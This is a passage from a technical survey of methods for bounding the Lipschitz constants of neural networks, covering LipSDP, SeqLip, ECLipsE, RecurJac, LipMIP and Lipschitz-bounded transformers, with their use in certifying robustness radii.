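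1. Limit the activation norms. The token embeddings, which are the vectors that enter the first block, have norm at most 1. An attention block can multiply the norm by at most $\|W_O\|\,\|W_V\|/3$, where the division by 3 is part of the design. An MLP block can multiply it by the product of its two weight norms, divided by 1.1289 to account for a rescaled activation function. The residual average then combines this with the norm before the block.
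2. Limit the gains. An MLP block has the same factor as in the first stage. An attention block contributes $\|W_O\|/3$, times the sum of the norms of $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, times the attention bound above with the norms from the first stage. Each residual average combines the block's gain with that of the skip connection, and the 24 results multiply.

With a cap of 1, no activation norm can exceed 1 and no block amplifies anything, so the bound comes almost entirely from a factor of 8 that scales the final scores.

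With a cap of 16, the activation norms contribute most to the bound. Newhouse and colleagues do not break down their figure, but we can estimate the parts by setting every weight norm to 16. The limit on the activation norm then grows by a factor of about 4.5 at each attention block and 10.4 at each MLP block, or 47 for the pair, and reaches about $10^{18}$ by the last attention block. An attention block's gain contains the square of this limit, so the gain grows by a factor of about 2,200 from one attention block to the next.

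The estimate is $10^{274}$, while Newhouse and colleagues report $10^{264}$. For a cap of 8, the estimate is $10^{137}$, and they report $10^{134}$ with spectral normalization. About 221 of the 274 orders of magnitude come from the growing activation norms, 41 from the weights of the attention blocks and 12 from the MLP blocks.

Removing the normalization layers may therefore have made the bound much larger. If each block began with an RMS normalization layer with $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ and no learned scale, the activation norm would return to 1 at the start of each block. The gain of these 24 layers would add about 60 orders of magnitude to the bound, but resetting the activation norm would remove 221, leaving a bound of roughly $10^{113}$.

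### Accuracy and activation size

Newhouse and colleagues started from the NanoGPT speedrun, a benchmark in which people compete to train a small GPT-2-like model as quickly as possible. They trained their models on internet text. The table gives the largest activation entry and the accuracy on held-out text, which is how often the token the model rated most likely was the correct next token.

| Weight control | Cap | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
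|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Spectral hard cap | 8 | $10^{105}$ | 34.8% | 71 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalization | 8 | $10^{134}$ | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalization | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 160 |
| LipsFormer design, weight decay only | none | $10^{130}$ | 30.1% | 61 |
| Standard speedrun model | none | no finite bound | 39.4% | 148,480 |

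The model with a cap of 16 matched the standard one but needed 2.8 billion tokens of training text, while all the others in the table used 0.7 billion. Without any weight control, the modified architecture diverged during training. The limits on the weights therefore helped keep training stable, even where the resulting Lipschitz bound is extremely large.

Accuracy fell from 39.4% to 21.2% with the bound of 10. The narrow range of attention scores may be one reason, but every weight matrix in that model also had a cap of 1, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Newhouse and colleagues report no model on this benchmark with a bound between 10 and $10^{105}$, so we don't know how accuracy changes in that range.

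Newhouse and colleagues' small model of Shakespeare's text did much better. It has about 2 million parameters and three pairs of attention and MLP blocks, and predicts one character at a time. With caps of around 2, it reached a Lipschitz bound below 2 and 60% accuracy. Its validation loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline that is wider, twice as deep and trained for more than twice as many steps. They caution that the baseline may be poorly tuned, and they used a different optimizer. Their lowest loss was 1.20, from a model with a bound of 6.02.

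The small model can have both a low bound and a low loss partly because it is shallow. Activation norms compound from one pair of blocks to the next, and each attention block's bound includes the square of all the growth before it. The squared growth per pair therefore enters the overall bound $0+1+2 = 3$ times with three pairs, and 66 times with twelve.

### What $10^{264}$ leaves unknown

The activations are good evidence that the bound of $10^{264}$ is far too large. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation entry was 160, so no activation norm exceeded 160, while the calculation allows norms of around $10^{18}$. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from the worst case.

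But this accounts for only part of the bound. If we limit every activation norm in the estimate above to 160, the product is still about $10^{101}$. Another input could produce larger activations, so this figure is not a guaranteed bound, but it suggests that better limits on the activations would not be enough and that a useful bound would also have to account for how the blocks interact.

Small activations do not imply a small Lipschitz constant. In the three-token example, no input or output exceeds 10, but the slope is 67. Newhouse and colleagues did not measure Jacobian norms for the language models, so we have no lower bound to compare with $10^{264}$ and cannot say how loose it is. We also cannot tell whether the bounded model is less sensitive than the standard one. The standard model has no finite bound because some of its components have no global Lipschitz constant, but we cannot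 infer its slope on ordinary text from that.

Even the bound of 10 would certify little about the model's predictions. It limits the RMS change over all the scores at a position, one for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so an RMS change of 10 could come from a single score changing by more than 2,000. Replacing one token with another is also a large step in this norm, since two perpendicular embeddings of norm 1 are 1.41 apart.

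### Certified radii for transformers

Brau and colleagues consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilizing training than to certification, and they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They may have missed an exception, but the work described above fits their assessment, since Kim and colleagues, Qi and colleagues, and Newhouse and colleagues reported no certified radii for a transformer.

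The difficulty with discrete tokens doesn't arise for image classifiers, because pixel values can change by small amounts, but LipsFormer's attention bound is too large to certify a useful radius for them. If one attention layer had the bound of 390 million calculated above and the rest of the network were 1-Lipschitz, a margin of 10 would give a certified radius of about $2\times10^{-8}$, far less than the step of 1/255 between consecutive pixel values.

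## Tighter global bounds computed after training

After training fixes the weights, the only way to prove a larger certified radius is to compute a tighter bound. Post-hoc bounds improve on the product bound, which uses a single number from each layer, by using more of the information in the weights, including the directions in which neighbouring layers stretch their inputs. These bounds hold for all inputs. Most of the methods for computing them were designed for fully connected networks.

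### SeqLip

Scaman and Virmaux designed SeqLip to account for misalignment between neighbouring layers. The singular value decomposition $W_k = U_k\Sigma_kV_k^\top$ writes a layer in terms of its input directions (the columns of $V_k$), its output directions (the columns of $U_k$) and its singular values (the diagonal of $\Sigma_k$). In the Jacobian, the ReLU matrix $D_k$ stands between the output directions of one layer and the input directions of the next. SeqLip computes one factor for each such pair of layers:

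$$L(f) \le \prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\ \max_{D_k}\ \big\|S_{k+1}V_{k+1}^\top D_k\, U_k S_k\big\|.$$

Each maximum is over all diagonal matrices with entries between 0 and 1. For the first and last layers, $S_k$ is $\Sigma_k$. For the layers in between, it is the square root of $\Sigma_k$, because each of these layers belongs to two pairs.

With one hidden layer, SeqLip's bound has a single factor, the largest possible norm of $W_2DW_1$, which is the best bound that slope restriction allows. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b_2)$ this bound is 1, while the product bound is 2. In a deeper network, SeqLip takes the worst case for each pair of layers separately, even if no single change to the input could produce all of them.

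Finding each maximum requires searching the $2^n$ activation patterns of $n$ units. Scaman and Virmaux try every pattern for layers of up to 20 units. For wider layers they use gradient ascent, which may stop below the maximum and give a value too small to be a valid bound. The error was at most 1% wherever they could check it. For convolutional networks, they also keep only the 200 largest singular values of each layer, which can lower the result further. The SeqLip figures for the convolutional networks in this table, including AlexNet, are therefore estimates, not guaranteed upper bounds.

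| Network | Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Lower bound found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two inputs | 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 |
| Fully connected, two inputs | 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 4 | 174 | 86 | 25.5 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 10 | 4.5 million | 820,000 | 108 |
| AlexNet | 8 | 36.2 million | 5.45 million | none |

A grid search comes close to the true constant when a network has only two inputs. For the ten-layer network of this kind, the SeqLip bound is about 8 times smaller than the layer-by-layer product but still about 144 times larger than the grid search value. In the idealized case of random, unrelated directions, SeqLip would have improved on the product by a factor of $\pi^9$, or about 30,000. Misalignment between neighbouring layers therefore accounts for only a small part of the looseness here. For AlexNet, SeqLip improves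 on the product by a factor of 6.6, and Scaman and Virmaux leave open whether the resulting bound of 5.45 million is close to the true constant.

### Optimizing the scale of each hidden unit

Rescaling the hidden units of a ReLU network can lower its product bound without changing the function it computes. Kuang and colleagues search for the best scales, one per hidden unit, with a standard quasi-Newton optimizer.

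Unlike SeqLip, this search minimizes the bound, and every set of scales gives a valid one. We can therefore stop at any time and still have a guarantee, as long as we don't underestimate the final spectral norms.

On their MNIST network, the search took 31 seconds to lower the bound from 26.78 to 21.94. But rescaling doesn't use slope restriction, so it leaves the bound for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b_2)$ at 2.

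### LipSDP with one hidden layer

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, turn slope restriction into an inequality that an optimization program can use. Consider two inputs whose difference is the vector $d$. The numbers entering the hidden units differ by $v = W_1d$, since the biases cancel. Let $h$ be the resulting difference between the ReLU outputs. For each unit, $h_i = s_iv_i$ for some slope $s_i$ between 0 and 1, so

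$$h_i(v_i-h_i) = s_i(1-s_i)\,v_i^2 \ge 0.$$

The network's outputs differ by $W_2h$, and we want to prove that $\|W_2h\|^2 \le \rho\,\|d\|^2$ for the smallest possible $\rho$. Choose a nonnegative multiplier $t_i$ for each unit and put these numbers on the diagonal of a matrix $T$. Now suppose that

$$\|W_2h\|^2 + 2h^\top T(W_1d-h) \le \rho\,\|d\|^2 \quad\text{for all vectors } d \text{ and } h.$$

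For any $d$ and $h$ that the network can produce, the added term is a sum of the slope inequalities with nonnegative weights, so it is at least zero. Dropping it leaves $\|W_2h\|^2 \le \rho\,\|d\|^2$, so $\sqrt\rho$ is a valid Lipschitz bound.

The condition also has to hold for vectors $h$ that no layer of ReLUs could produce. This makes it stricter than necessary but easy to check, because it now says that a symmetric matrix has no positive eigenvalue:

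$$\begin{pmatrix}-\rho I & W_1^\top T\\ TW_1 & W_2^\top W_2-2T\end{pmatrix} \preceq 0.$$

The entries of this matrix are linear in $\rho$ and $T$, so minimizing $\rho$ under this condition is a semidefinite program, which standard solvers can solve in polynomial time.

For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b_2)$, we can find the answer by hand. Write $p$ and $q$ for the two entries of $h$ and set both multipliers to 1. Then

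$$(p-q)^2+2p(d-p)+2q(d-q) = d^2-(p+q-d)^2 \le d^2.$$

So $\rho = 1$ and the bound is 1, half the product bound.

For $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$, the multipliers 1 and 3/2 turn the left-hand side into $9d^2-(p+q-3d)^2-q^2$. This proves a bound of 3, while the best rescaled product is 5. For the earlier sum of three ReLUs with weight vectors $(3,0)$, $(-2,2)$ and $(-2,-2)$, the multipliers 4/3, 2 and 2 prove a bound of 4. This is the true constant, and finding it did not require comparing subsets of units.

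LipSDP can't always match the best slope-based bound, which is NP-hard to compute. One example is a sum of three ReLUs whose weight vectors have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. No subset of these vectors has a sum longer than 1, so the best slope-based bound is 1. The smallest bound that LipSDP can prove is $\sqrt{9/8}$, or about 1.06, and the product bound is about 2.12.

With one multiplier per unit, LipSDP's bound is never larger than the smallest product bound obtainable by rescaling the hidden units. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* shows that one choice of multipliers gives exactly the product bound, so LipSDP's minimum over all multipliers cannot be larger. Kuang and colleagues point out that rescaling the hidden units only changes which multipliers are best, so LipSDP gives the same bound for every scaling of the network, including the one with the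 smallest product.

### Why LipSDP cannot use the biases

The biases cancelled when we subtracted one input from the other, so LipSDP's bound must hold for every choice of biases. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b_2)$, it therefore cannot be less than 1, even when the biases are equal and the true constant is 0. LipSDP also treats dead neurons as if they could be active.

To do better, a method has to track where the two inputs are as well as how far apart they are. A paper by Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler (October 2026) uses what its title calls a two-copy transformation, presumably with one copy of the network for each input. According to Kuang and colleagues, the method combines semidefinite programming with an exponential-time algorithm to reduce some of these weaknesses. The exponential running time probably limits it to small networks.

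### An error in the original program

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions of LipSDP. LipSDP-Neuron uses one multiplier per hidden unit, as above, and LipSDP-Layer uses one per layer. LipSDP-Network, supposedly the most accurate, adds a multiplier for every pair of units. The argument for these extra multipliers was that all units use the same activation function. Any two points on its graph are joined by a line with slope between 0 and 1, even if the points come from different units.

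Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed that this does not work. LipSDP compares two inputs, so a pair of units involves four points on the graph instead of two. Suppose two ReLUs receive 0 and 1 for one input, and $-1.5$ and 0 for the other. From the first input to the second, the first unit's value falls by 1.5 before the ReLU and by 0 after it, while the second unit's value falls by 1 both before and after. Subtracting the second unit's difference from the first's gives 0.5 before the ReLUs and $-1$ after them, so the ratio is $-2$, which is outside the range from 0 to 1.

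The error can make the bound far too small. Pauli and colleagues give the example

$$f(x) = \tanh(x+1)-\tanh(x-1)-0.5,$$

which closely follows a cosine between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$ and has a Lipschitz constant of about 1. Both hidden units always receive the same change. The false inequality then forces their outputs to change equally as well, so the changes cancel and the program accepts any positive bound, however small. It would also accept any positive bound for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b_2)$, even with different biases.

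The correction allows only diagonal matrices $T$, so LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer remain valid. For the sigmoid activation, Pauli and colleagues also cap the slope at its maximum of 1/4, whereas Fazlyab and colleagues allow slopes up to 1. The lower cap also tightens the product bound, by a factor of 4 per hidden layer.

Fazlyab and colleagues reported that the bounds from LipSDP-Network almost matched a lower bound on the true constant. This is no longer evidence of accuracy, since the program can return numbers below the true constant. Their lower bound is also unreliable for ReLU networks. It is the norm of the matrix product $W_K\cdots W_1$, which is the network's Jacobian when every unit is active, but in some networks no input activates every unit. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its constant is 1, but its matrix product is 2.

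LipSDP-Neuron allows every slope between 0 and 1, including slope 1 at every unit, so its bound cannot be smaller than the norm of the product of the weight matrices. For MNIST networks with five hidden layers and test accuracy above 97%, Fazlyab and colleagues found that LipSDP-Neuron gave smaller bounds than SeqLip. They describe the true constants as very close to the norm of the matrix product. If the LipSDP-Neuron bounds are also close to that norm, a method that uses only the slope restriction could hardly improve them, but the true constants could still be much lower.

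### Deeper networks and running times

For a network with several hidden layers, we add the slope inequalities of every layer. The matrix in the program then has one block for the input and one for each hidden layer, so its size grows with the total number of units.

On a 9-core computer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 units, 28 seconds for 1,000 units and 12 minutes for 3,000. Doubling the width from 1,500 to 3,000 multiplied the time by nine. LipSDP-Layer was about a third faster at the largest width.

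Fazlyab and colleagues handled deep networks by splitting them into short sub-networks, bounding each one and multiplying the bounds. With sub-networks of five layers, LipSDP-Neuron bounded a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 units in about 12 minutes, and LipSDP-Layer took less than 4. But the final bound is a product of 100 separate bounds, so misalignment between neighbouring sub-networks makes it loose again.

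Kuang and colleagues cite one of these experiments as evidence that the product bound can be too large by a factor of more than $10^{20}$. The number comes from a plot for a network with 100 hidden layers, which Fazlyab and colleagues had split into sub-networks of six. The weights were drawn at random from a normal distribution, so the figure does not describe a trained network. A factor this large is also unsurprising at that depth, since an average factor of 1.6 per layer compounds to more than $10^{20}$ over 100 layers.

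Other researchers have made the large program easier to solve without loosening its bound. Each layer interacts only with its neighbours, so most blocks of the matrix are zero. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this pattern to replace the large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones. Its computational advantage over LipSDP grows with depth. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes EP-LipSDP, which rewrites the program as an eigenvalue problem with the same optimal bound.

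### ECLipsE

Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, go through the network one layer at a time. In the notation used above, they start from $M_0 = I$ and compute

$$M_k = 2T_k - T_kW_kM_{k-1}^{-1}W_k^\top T_k$$

for each hidden layer. If every $M_k$ has only positive eigenvalues, the Lipschitz constant of the network is at most

$$\sqrt{\big\|W_KM_{K-1}^{-1}W_K^\top\big\|}.$$

If the input changes by a distance of at most 1, the change $h_k$ in the output of hidden layer $k$ satisfies $h_k^\top M_kh_k \le 1$, so it lies inside an ellipsoid defined by $M_k$. The final formula gives the length of the longest vector that the last layer can produce from a change inside the last ellipsoid. The product bound does the same with a ball in place of each ellipsoid. Because a ball has the same radius in every direction, it can't represent which directions the earlier layers shrank.

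For fixed multipliers, this calculation gives the same bound as LipSDP. ECLipsE loses accuracy only because it chooses the multipliers one layer at a time. At layer $k$, it solves a small semidefinite program for the $T_k$ that minimizes the longest possible change after the next linear layer. It then keeps that $T_k$, even though a different one might give a tighter bound once later layers are included. With one hidden layer, the next linear layer is the last one, so ECLipsE and LipSDP-Neuron give the same bound.

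Each of these programs is only as large as one layer, and the memory needed does not grow with depth. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* describes the bounds as nearly as tight as LipSDP's in experiments.

On the MNIST network of Kuang and colleagues, ECLipsE took 4 minutes and 46 seconds to compute its bound of 17.88, and they expected LipSDP to take several times longer. ECLipsE's reduction beyond the rescaled product must come from slope restriction, because rescaling had already found the best scales. LipSDP might reduce the bound a little more. All of these methods give modest improvements on this shallow network, and even ECLipsE lowers the product by only a third.

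### Formulas that need no solver

For networks too wide even for ECLipsE, Xu and Sivaranjani propose ECLipsE-Fast, which replaces the small program at each layer with the formula

$$T_k = \frac{1}{\big\|W_kM_{k-1}^{-1}W_k^\top\big\|}\,I.$$

This takes one norm calculation per layer. They report that their methods can be several thousand times faster than earlier ones on deep networks, depending on which of the two they use. But the formula gives all units in a layer the same multiplier, which does not depend on the next layer. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b_2)$ it sets both multipliers to 1/2, which gives a bound of $\sqrt2$ instead of 1.

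*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* shows that we can multiply the right-hand side of the formula by any number $c$ between 0 and 2 and still get a valid bound. ECLipsE-Fast is the case $c = 1$. In the example, the bound is $\sqrt{2/c}$, which approaches 1 as $c$ approaches 2. The best $c$ at one layer depends on all the later layers, so there is no simple rule for choosing it.

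The paper also gives formulas that assign a separate multiplier to each unit. One replaces the norm with the sums of absolute values in the rows of $W_kM_{k-1}^{-1}W_k^\top$, which takes less computation. The paper notes that we cannot tell in advance which formula will give the smallest bound for a particular network, but every bound is valid, so we can compute several and keep the smallest. In the paper's experiments, the new bounds improved on ECLipsE-Fast across various architectures. They can still be looser than LipSDP's because the multipliers come from formulas instead of an optimization over all layers.

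Power iteration is also less risky here because $c$ can be chosen freely. If it underestimates the norm in ECLipsE-Fast by 10%, the effect is the same as choosing $c = 1.11$, and the bound is still valid. Only the norm in the last step must not be an underestimate.

LipLT uses slope restriction without any multipliers. It splits the activation into a linear part and a remainder. For ReLU, the split is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \frac12z+\frac12|z|$, and the remainder has slopes between $-\frac12$ and $\frac12$. With one hidden layer, this gives

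$$L(f) \le \tfrac12\,\|W_2W_1\| + \tfrac12\,\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|.$$

*Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) describes this splitting as intermediate between the product bound and LipSDP. The improvement comes from the first term, where misaligned or opposing weights can cancel. In a deeper network, we repeat the split at each layer and need the norm of every run of consecutive matrices, or 55 norms for ten linear layers. The second term is half the product bound, so LipLT can improve on that bound by at most a factor of 2 per hidden layer.

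This table shows the methods' results for networks with one hidden layer. The diagonal matrices come from the earlier example, where $W_1$ multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and $W_2$ multiplies the second by 10.

| Function | Product | Best rescaling | LipLT | ECLipsE-Fast | LipSDP-Layer | LipSDP-Neuron | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b_2)$, different biases | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
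| $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ | 5.10 | 5 | 3.05 | 3.67 | 3.05 | 3 | 1 |
| $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)$ with the diagonal matrices | 100 | 10 | 55 | 70.9 | 50.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Three ReLUs with weights 120 degrees apart | 2.12 | 2.12 | 1.06 | 1.5 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1 |

LipLT, ECLipsE-Fast and LipSDP-Layer all give bounds at least five times too large for the diagonal matrices, because none of them can adjust the units separately. If we rescale the hidden units first, all three give a bound of 10. Combining the 31-second search of Kuang and colleagues with one of the fast formulas may therefore be worthwhile, although the bound for a deep network could still be loose for other reasons.

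### Convolutional and residual networks

Fazlyab and colleagues suggest applying LipSDP to a convolution by writing it as a large matrix, which is possible because a convolution is linear. But a layer with 64 channels on a 32 by 32 image has 65,536 hidden units, while their largest program for a single hidden layer had 3,000.

Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, avoid the large matrix by treating the network as a system that changes over time, with one layer per time step. They look for quadratic measures $V_k$ of the difference between two signals, one for each layer, such that $V_k \le V_{k-1}$. $V$ must be at least the squared distance at the output and at most $\gamma^2$ times the squared distance at the input, which makes $\gamma$ a Lipschitz bound. As in ECLipsE, there is one constraint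 per layer, but the calculation starts from the output.

Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer describe a convolution as a system from control theory that scans the image position by position and stores only the values the filter still needs. With 3 by 3 filters and 64 channels, it stores 128 numbers for each of the two scanning directions, whatever the size of the image. The method also covers pooling, skip connections and activations that sort groups of units. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, they report that it gives significantly lower bounds than the product of spectral norms and scales better than LipSDP.

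Slope inequalities can remove the looseness of the sum rule for residual blocks. Take the block $x-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, for which the sum rule gives 2. If the input changes by $d$ and the ReLU output by $p$, the block's output changes by $d-p$. Adding the slope inequality with multiplier 1 gives

$$(d-p)^2+2p(d-p) = d^2-p^2 \le d^2,$$

so the bound is 1, which is the true constant. The SLL blocks of Araujo and colleagues satisfy an inequality of this kind by construction, so no program has to run after training.

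## Exact and local Lipschitz constants

Post-hoc global bounds such as LipSDP hold for every input, but a certificate for one image only needs a bound that holds near that image. In a small ball around the image, many ReLUs never change state. A ReLU that stays inactive contributes nothing to the Jacobian there, so we can remove it before computing norms.

### Removing fixed neurons

A first-layer unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$ has pre-activation $w^\top x_0 + b$ at the centre $x_0$ of the ball, and this changes by at most $r\|w\|$ within a distance $r$ of $x_0$. If $w^\top x_0 + b + r\|w\| \le 0$, the unit is inactive throughout the ball, so we can delete its row from the first weight matrix and its column from the second. Deleting a row or column never raises a spectral norm, so the product of the reduced matrices' norms is never larger than the global product bound. *Training Certifiably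 Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves this.

Suppose the top class score minus a rival's score is

$$m(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(10x-20).$$

The input weights $(1, 10)$ have norm $\sqrt{101}$ and the output weights $(1,-1)$ have norm $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 14.2. For $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, the second unit has an input between $-30$ and $-10$, so it is inactive. Removing it leaves one input weight of 1 and one output weight of 1, and the bound falls to 1. This is the true local constant, because $m(x) = x + 3$ in that region.

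A local bound for a deeper layer depends on how far that layer's input can move. Avant and Morgansen (2020), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions*, multiply the radius of the input ball by each layer's local bound and use the result as the radius for the next layer. On one graphics card this took 2 seconds for a small MNIST network and 72 minutes for AlexNet. The bounds were well below the layer-by-layer product for small balls, but each layer's bound rose to its full spectral norm as the ball grew. They expect the method to be too conservative for deep networks, since any looseness in one layer enlarges the ball for the next.

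### The certified radius from a local bound

A local bound says nothing about inputs outside its ball. If $L(r)$ is valid within a distance $r$ of the input and $M$ is the margin there, the certified radius is therefore

$$\min\!\left(r,\ \frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L(r)}\right).$$

The example shows why the minimum is necessary. At $x = 0$ the margin is 3. Since $m$ is already the difference between two scores, we divide by its own Lipschitz constant, without the $\sqrt2$. On a ball of radius 1, $L = 1$, which gives $3/1 = 3$, but the certificate covers only a distance of 1. A radius of 3 would be wrong, because $m$ becomes negative just beyond $x = 2.56$.

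To certify images at a fixed radius, we set $r$ to that radius and check whether the margin exceeds $\sqrt2\,L(r)\,r$. To find the largest certified radius for one image, we search over $r$. The certified radius can't exceed $r$, but a larger ball raises $L(r)$, so the best $r$ is where the two terms in the minimum cross. In the example, this is $r = 2$, and the certified radius is also 2. In any larger ball, the second unit can become active, so the product returns to 14.2 and the certified radius drops to 0.21.

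Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, avoid this sudden drop by using many balls at once. At a distance $t$ from the centre, the slope is at most $L(t)$, so the total change in the score difference over a distance $R$ is at most

$$\int_0^R L(t)\,dt.$$

Any $R$ for which this integral is smaller than the margin is a certified radius. In the example, the margin is 3 and the integral reaches 2 at a distance of 2. It grows by the remaining 1 over a further $1/14.2$, so the certified radius is 2.07. Zhang and colleagues approximate the integral by dividing $R$ into 30 steps and using the bound at the outer end of each step, so the sum never underestimates the integral.

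### Bounding the entries of the Jacobian

Deleting inactive units still leaves a product of norms, whereas RecurJac bounds each entry of the Jacobian over the ball. For a ReLU network it works as follows:

1. Find the range of the number entering each ReLU. Its slope is then known to be 0, known to be 1, or undecided.
2. Start with the last two linear layers. Each entry of their joint Jacobian is a sum over the units between them, with one term per unit: outgoing weight times slope times incoming weight. For an upper bound, set the undecided slopes to 1 in positive terms and to 0 in negative terms.
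3. Move back one layer. Each term now contains an entry from the previous step in place of the outgoing weight. If the sign of that entry is known, we know which slope is the worst case, so we can fix the slope and merge the weight matrices on either side of it. This gives a shallower network, to which the same procedure applies. If the sign is unknown, use the worst end of the entry's range.
4. Take the largest absolute value that each entry of the full Jacobian can have. The norm of the resulting matrix is a valid local bound.

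In the example, the derivative is $s_1 - 10s_2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the slopes of the two units. In a ball of radius 2.5, the first unit is always active and the second can be active or inactive, so the derivative lies between $-9$ and 1. The bound is therefore 9, which is the true constant in that ball, while the product of norms gives 14.2. Beyond a radius of 3, both units can be active or inactive, and the bound rises to 10 and stays there for all larger balls.

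Zhang and colleagues observed the same levelling off in trained networks. As the ball grew, the local bound approached a fixed value, in effect a global bound, that was still orders of magnitude below the product bound. On small balls, RecurJac's bounds were up to 100 times smaller than those of Fast-Lip, an earlier method without the recursion. Computing one bound for the largest network they tested, a fully connected CIFAR-10 classifier with ten layers of up to 2,048 units, took 10.5 seconds on a single processor core.

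The balls in these tests and the certificates for a three-layer MNIST network both measure distance by the largest change to any pixel. The average certified distance against the runner-up class was 0.023, compared with 0.018 for Fast-Lip. It was 0.116 for a version trained on adversarial examples with changes of up to 0.3. We can't tell how much of the gap between 0.116 and 0.3 comes from the bound, because the training might also have failed to make the network robust up to 0.3.

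### Keeping the slopes linear

RecurJac loses accuracy when both the slope and the sign of a Jacobian entry are undecided. Suppose an entry $J$ lies between $-1.5$ and $1.5$ and a slope $s$ lies between 0 and 1. RecurJac then allows $sJ$ to be anything from $-1.5$ to $1.5$, whatever $J$ is. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, use two straight lines instead:

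$$\tfrac12J - 0.75 \;\le\; sJ \;\le\; \tfrac12J + 0.75.$$

These limits are half as far apart. They still contain $J$, so we can substitute the expression for $J$ from the later layers, after which some terms may cancel. Shi and colleagues prove that no other pair of straight lines is tighter.

The table gives their bounds, averaged over the first 100 test images of each dataset. Distance again means the largest change in any coordinate, for both inputs and outputs, so these numbers are not comparable with Euclidean constants.

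| Network | Product of layer norms | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues | Seconds per image (Shi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers, convolutional | 1.7 million | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 |
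| TinyImageNet, 6 layers, convolutional | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 |

We can tighten a bound further by choosing an undecided ReLU and bounding its active and inactive cases separately. The larger of the two bounds is valid for the whole ball, and we can keep splitting while time allows. With about a minute per image, this branch-and-bound method lowered the first figure in the table from 688 to 397. For the convolutional MNIST network, it only lowered the bound from 5,473 to 5,459, presumably because too many ReLUs were undecided for a minute of splitting to make much difference.

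Even the best of these bounds can be too large to certify a useful radius. Under this measure of distance, the top score can fall by $Lr$ while a rival rises by $Lr$, so the certified radius is at most $M/(2L)$. With a margin of $M = 10$, the six-layer CIFAR-10 network would have a certified radius of about $5\times10^{-6}$, roughly 800 times smaller than the step between neighbouring pixel values. The fully connected MNIST network, with its bound of 397, would have a radius of about 0.013, or three steps. The calculation must also be repeated for each image. At 30 seconds each, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would take three and a half days.

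### Exact constants

If we keep splitting until no ReLU is undecided, the network is linear on every remaining piece of the region, and the largest Jacobian norm among these pieces is the exact constant. Jordan and Dimakis use a standard mixed-integer programming solver for this search. A binary variable records the state of each undecided ReLU, and linear constraints tie it to the sign of that ReLU's input. These constraints limit the search to activation patterns that some input in the region produces. Their program, LipMIP, handles distances that linear constraints can express, such as the largest change in any coordinate, but not Euclidean distance.

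LipMIP becomes too slow even on small networks. Shi and colleagues ran it on fully connected networks with 16 inputs. With 32 units per hidden layer, it found the exact local constant of 12.13 in 16 seconds, while their method gave a bound of 12.28 without splitting. With 64 units, LipMIP had not finished after 1,000 seconds, and its best upper bound by then was 103, worse than the product bound of 33. Their method with splitting gave a bound of 16.3 in 14 seconds.

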